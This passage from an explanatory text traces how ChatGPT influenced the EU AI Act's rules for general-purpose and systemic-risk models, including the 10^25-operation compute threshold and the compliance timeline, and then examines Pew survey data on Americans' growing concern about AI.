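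ChatGPT had more influence on the Parliament. In late April 2023, as Italy was preparing to readmit the chatbot, a group of lawmakers agreed that companies would have to disclose the copyrighted material used to develop their generative tools, according to Reuters reporters Mukherjee, Weir and Sharma. In June the Parliament voted for separate duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November because they feared for European AI companies, and they preferred codes of conduct to binding rules for the models themselves. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act became law in August 2024.

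### The rules for general-purpose models

The final Act regulates the model separately from the products built on it. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on a model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary partly addresses the complaint in "Stochastic Parrots" about undocumented data, but it is much less than Bender and colleagues had asked for. Developers who publish their models openly don't have to write the technical documentation or provide information to companies building on the model, unless the model falls into a stricter category.

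That category covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model weights against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The approximation used above for GPT-3 shows what this means:

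6 × parameters × training tokens > 10²⁵

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ training operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but nobody can list a model's abilities in advance. Computation is a rough measure of danger, because better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained for translation. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or apply the same rules to models below it, and lets developers argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

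The bans have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose rules since August 2, 2025. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk uses, the center of the original draft, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support for companies were available, or until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

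The Commission now supervises these models centrally, which avoids the kind of jurisdiction dispute that undid Italy's fine. But it gained the power to punish developers more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the Garante acted four months after the launch, using a law from 2016.

### Did ChatGPT make people more worried?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

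| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Each of the first three surveys included more than 10,000 people, so chance cannot explain a rise of 14 points. The rise happened during the eight months in which ChatGPT became famous, so the chatbot may explain it.

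But Pew carried out the December 2022 survey about two weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT already had more than a million users, and found almost no change from the year before. By the following summer Americans had also read about Sydney, GPT-4, Italy's order, both open letters and Hinton's resignation from Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI. ChatGPT led to some of these events, but someone made worried about AI by a newspaper story about extinction was not reacting to the chatbot itself. Pew also asked about AI in general, including face recognition and self-driving cars.

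Direct experience does not seem to be the main cause. In another Pew question, only 18% of American adults said in the summer of 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT, far fewer than the 52% who were mostly concerned. By early 2025, 34% had used it, but concern had stayed about the same. To separate the causes, researchers would have needed to follow the same people from before the launch and compare those who used the chatbot, those who only read about it and those who did neither.
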